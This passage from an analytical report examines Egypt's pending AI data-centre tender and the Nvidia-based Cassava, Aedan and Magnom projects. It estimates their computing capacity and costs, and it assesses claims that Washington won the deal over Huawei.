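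The visit reveals little about Egypt's thinking, except that American interest in the tender did not stop Sisi from endorsing Chinese work on data centres and chips a week later. He could have asked for vaguer wording but apparently saw no need. The endorsement did not keep the Americans out either. Soon after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met a group of US data-centre developers.

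## The Nvidia-based projects and the state of the tender

By early December 2026 there was still no public word on who had won the tender. In the three months after Xi's visit, Egyptian ministers had discussed or launched several other data-centre projects involving American companies or technology. The largest, the $1 billion Cassava project, is a commercial venture, and Cassava had been planning to expand in Egypt for more than a year. Some coverage treated the project as Washington's response to Huawei, but there is no evidence that the State Department arranged it or that it replaces the tender.

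### The minister's meeting with American developers

Raafat Hindi, the communications minister, met the American developers on 3 September, the day after Xi left Cairo. Ahmed El-Hefny, chairman of the data-centre developer Heka Data, led the visitors. Youm7 lists the Egyptians who attended: the heads of the telecoms regulator and of the agency that promotes the IT industry, a ministry official who oversees technology projects, and executives from the operator Telecom Egypt. It names none of the American companies and lists no US official.

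Even Heka's nationality is unclear. ITWeb Africa's *Egypt explores hyperscale data centre hub* calls it a US-based company, while Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026) lists Heka and the US consortium separately.

The two sides discussed a zone for AI and very large data centres, including its likely size, its phases, and the investment and regulations it would need, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt explores hyperscale data centre and AI zone*. The plan was at an early stage. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt eyes hyperscale data centre, AI zone* reports that the visitors presented their vision and said they wanted to complete the necessary studies.

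Heka's project seems unconnected to the State Department's search for a counteroffer, although the timing suggests a link. Business Today Egypt's *EETC & Heca Data study electricity needs for planned data center* (2026) reports that Heka had signed a memorandum with Egypt's state grid company by 25 June, two months before the bid became public, to work out how much electricity its project would need. The State Department had approached two chipmakers and a cloud company about a bid for a government order, whereas Heka brought property and infrastructure developers to talk about a zone that would need outside investors. One of the American firms, which nobody has named, could also have been in touch with the department, but no source reports it.

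### The two agreements behind the Cassava project

The partners launched the Cassava project at the Grand Egyptian Museum a few days later. The ceremony had probably taken place by late on 7 September, when the Egyptian daily Al-Dostor published Hindi's speech at the launch. However, most reports and Cassava Technologies' press release, *Launch of Egypt’s First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, date the signing to 8 September, and Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt launches $1bn data centre project, first sovereign AI facility* dates it to Wednesday, which was the 9th.

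Many accounts describe a single $1 billion AI data centre that runs on Nvidia chips. There were in fact two agreements, as ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment* makes clear:

- Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric agreed to set up Africa Data Centres Egypt, a general data-centre venture. The 200-megawatt target and the $1 billion belong to this agreement.
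- Vodafone Business and Cassava agreed separately to open an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre that trains and runs AI models. The Nvidia chips belong to this one.

Developing Telecoms' *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* calls the agreements "separate but related" and places the AI factory inside the larger project. That is probably right, but nobody has said how much of the site the AI factory will occupy.

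Williams (2026) reports in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* that Vodafone Business will sell cloud services to its corporate customers, Cassava will run the data centres and manage the relationship with Nvidia, and Elsewedy will build the site and its power connections, including substations and cables. Vodafone Egypt, a unit of the South African group Vodacom, will also co-invest through the joint venture, according to TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026).

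The partners plan to build the first 20 megawatts within three years, or by the autumn of 2029 if they count from the launch. They expect this stage to attract about $200 million in foreign direct investment. They have given no date for the full 200 megawatts. They also expect to create up to 200 direct jobs and about 2,000 indirect ones.

The AI factory will rent out accelerators to government bodies and businesses. Cassava Technologies also promises training in Nvidia's tools. The company's statement does not give the chip model, the number of chips or an opening date. tech.africa's *Egypt’s first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn* adds that the partners have not named a site. The chips would need an American export licence, and none of the partners has said that anyone has applied for one.

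Cassava's record suggests that the Egyptian timetable could slip. The company promised Nvidia-based computing in South Africa by June 2025 but began installing it only in March 2026, according to Williams, who cites bne IntelliNews. By 7 November 2026 nobody had publicly reported any construction milestone or customer contract for the Egyptian project.

### What 200 megawatts says about the number of chips

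A data centre's megawatt figure is the amount of power it can use. This doesn't directly measure computing power, but it limits the number of chips, because each accelerator needs power for itself, its server and its cooling. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* estimates that 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) can run roughly a million top-end Nvidia GPUs, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. That is probably too low for Nvidia's newest models, and 2 kilowatts is a safer assumption.

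At those rates, 20 megawatts could run between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, and 200 megawatts between 100,000 and 200,000. Huawei's offer equals about 300 Nvidia B300s in arithmetic speed, which would need about 0.6 megawatts. A first stage with only Nvidia chips would therefore have more than 30 times the computing power that Huawei proposed.

The project's $1 billion budget is too small to fill 200 megawatts with Nvidia B300 chips. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per chip, that would cost at least $4 billion. Even 10,000 chips would cost $400 million, twice the investment the partners expect in the first stage. The budget must therefore go mostly to buildings, power and cooling, with much of the space used for ordinary servers or customers' own equipment.

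A smaller AI factory would fit the funding better. If the partners spent a quarter of the first $200 million on chips, they could buy 1,250 B300s, which would use about 2.5 megawatts. Together, these would still have four times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's offer. The true figure could be much lower, or it could be higher, because Cassava and Vodafone may finance the AI factory separately and the $200 million counts only foreign investment. The claim that the Cassava project is much larger than Huawei's bid is well supported for the building, but it is unproven for AI computing without a chip count.

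The full 200-megawatt site would equal more than half of Africa's active data-centre capacity, which an industry association cited by Williams estimates at 360 megawatts. Williams mistakenly writes that the first 20 megawatts would represent 5.6 percent of Africa's "AI-ready" capacity, when they would equal 5.6 percent of all 360 megawatts. The same association considers only about 5 percent of Africa's data centres ready for AI. If those centres have a similar share of the capacity, they total about 18 megawatts, and the first stage in Egypt could double that.

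Demand and electricity supply are both reasons to doubt that the site will reach 200 megawatts soon. w.media's *Egyptian data center venture targets US$ 1 billion investment* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Arizton that Egypt's entire data-centre market will grow from $305 million in 2025 to $865 million in 2031. The news agency AFP raises the electricity problem in The Peninsula's *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026). tech.africa finds it somewhat reassuring that Elsewedy is a partner with a stake in the project, since a hired contractor would have less reason to care whether the power arrived.

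### How the project differs from the tender

| | Huawei's offer for the tender | Cassava project |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The Egyptian government | Businesses and government bodies that rent capacity |
| Use | Public services, including surveillance and military uses | Data hosting, cloud services and rented AI computing |
| Size | 2,008 chips, or perhaps 2 to 4 megawatts | 20 megawatts, later 200; number of chips unknown |
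| Finance | Price and source of money unknown | About $200 million in foreign investment at first, $1 billion in total |
| AI chip supplier | Huawei | Nvidia |
| Timetable | 12 months | Three years for the first stage |
| Status in December 2026 | No known decision | Agreements signed, no reported construction |

The estimate of 2 to 4 megawatts assumes that a Huawei chip needs about as much power as an Nvidia one.

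The two projects overlap most in training Egyptian AI models. In the launch speech, Hindi said that Egyptian developers had built Karnak, the national language model, with the limited computing available in the country, and that the new centre would let them go further. Huawei's training cloud would serve the same purpose. If the ministry could rent Nvidia chips inside Egypt, it would have less reason to buy 1,408 Ascend chips.

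But rented capacity is a poor substitute for the rest of the offer. The police or the army would probably hesitate to put a national population database, or cameras that search it, on a commercial cloud that foreign companies partly own and whose chips depend on American licences. Neither Cassava nor Vodafone has offered anything like iFlytek's recognition software. Cassava's timetable is also much longer, although the AI factory could open before the rest of the first stage. Egypt could easily rent capacity and accept the offer as well.

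### The Nvidia memorandum and the Aedan and Magnom project

The Egyptian government was also talking to Nvidia directly. *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 September that the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with the company on AI, computing, digital skills and start-ups. There is no known report that the two sides had signed it by December. Such memoranda rarely commit anyone to buy anything, but this one would let the ministry deal with Nvidia without going through Cassava or the State Department. The talks could have grown out of the department's approach to three companies in August, one of which was Nvidia. They could equally have followed from the Cassava launch. Al-Dostor reported that Vodafone Egypt's chief executive, Mohamed Abdallah, described his company there as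 Nvidia's first partner in the country.

The other large project is a $750 million AI and data-centre facility planned for the New Administrative Capital. The US technology firm Aedan Looking Glass leads it, in partnership with the property developer Magnom Properties, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026), published on 17 November. The headline calls both companies American, but the article describes Magnom as Saudi-backed.

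Six days earlier Youm7 had reported that the planning and investment ministers attended the signing of an agreement for a data centre at the Forbes International Tower, a Magnom development in the new capital. This is very probably the same project. The ministers' presence signals political support, as Hindi's did at the Cassava launch, but it does not make the government a customer. No later report says that construction has begun. It is not clear whose chips the centre would use, though an American technology company would probably choose American ones. The project has an American company in the lead and a budget of $750 million, three-quarters of the Cassava project's. It attracted far less attention, probably because it came ten weeks after Xi's visit rather than within the same week.

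### Whether the deal "went to Washington"

Alhurra, an outlet funded by the US government, presented the US as the winner in its headline, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. In the article, Lee writes that Huawei bid, Washington then made a rival offer, Hindi met the American developers, and "soon after" Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre with Nvidia technology. Lee does not say outright that one step caused the next, but a reader would naturally conclude that the Nvidia project was the American offer and that it had beaten Huawei's bid.

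The sequence closely follows AFP's report of 9 September, which also covers the bid, the visit, the meeting and the new data centre within a few paragraphs. Lee's wording may come from AFP's statement that news of the bid had "prompted Washington to push a rival offer". AFP also wrote that Xi and Sisi "did not sign concrete agreements". That is fair if it means contracts with a published value, but officials did sign an AI document in front of the two presidents, and its terms remain unknown. Contrasting a Chinese visit that produced nothing with an American deal worth $1 billion is therefore too simple.

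Only the technology part of the claim holds up. Nvidia would supply the chips for the AI factory, and Egyptian developers would learn Nvidia's software, which would make a later move to Ascend harder. Washington would keep the power to license each new shipment. These are gains for the United States by the standard of its own export policy.

Elsewedy is Egyptian. Cassava has African roots and has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cassava Technologies*. Vodafone Egypt belongs to a South African group, which the British company Vodafone controls. American firms would receive only what these partners spend on chips and software, which is probably less than half of the $1 billion by the arithmetic above. The rest would go on land, buildings, cables and cooling.

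There is even less evidence that the US government won the deal. No source shows that the State Department arranged, financed or even encouraged it. Cassava had also named Egypt as a future market long before the bid became public. In an early announcement, reprinted in Business Quest's *Cassava to upgrade its data centres with NVIDIA supercomputers*, it promised to launch in South Africa by June 2025 and listed Egypt among four countries to follow. It repeated the plan in September 2025 when it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, according to FinTech Gate's *Cassava Technologies and «Accenture» Accelerate Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Cloud Adoption Across Africa* (2025). Three companies could hardly have designed a joint venture of this size in the 12 days between Bloomberg's report and the launch.

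The simplest explanation is that Cassava carried out an existing plan and Egypt was glad to announce it. American officials might still have helped in unreported ways, for instance by indicating that a licence would be easy to get, and they could have known about Huawei's bid for months. Lee's broader point, that American companies sign much larger AI deals across the Middle East than Chinese companies do, rests mainly on deals in the Gulf and does not depend on the Egyptian example.

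Huawei was competing for a different deal, so it did not lose this one to Cassava. The Egyptian government could still award Huawei the tender without cancelling anything it has agreed with Cassava.

### The tender in December 2026

The outcome of the tender is unknown. Coverage of Egypt's data centres between September and mid-November describes new projects and plans, but no known report mentions an award, a cancellation, a revised offer from Huawei or a formal American bid. The latest known article to discuss Huawei's bid directly is Lee's, from 13 September. On 8 November, Williams mentioned reported competition between Chinese and American companies for Egyptian contracts but reported no developments. theCUBE Research had expected a decision around November, but none was announced that month.

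A government can take longer than three months to choose a supplier, so the delay alone means little. Egypt may also have decided privately, particularly if it chose Huawei, because announcing that choice could provoke the kind of US reaction that Malaysia faced.

An unannounced award to Huawei is more plausible than an unannounced award to an American group, though there is no direct evidence of either. The Trump administration wanted successes for its export programme and would have had strong reason to publicise a contract won against Huawei. The Egyptian government would have had little to fear from announcing an American win, since it had already sent ministers to the launch of private Nvidia-based and American-led projects.

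Egypt's wider plans make a quick choice between the two less necessary. *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in October the government was planning five to seven "mega data centres" over the next four to five years and expected some to sell services abroad by 2030. The communications ministry was still working on its national data-centre strategy, which is meant to estimate how much computing the state needs. Officials might reasonably want that estimate, and a clearer idea of what ministries could rent from Cassava, before buying 2,008 chips from any supplier.
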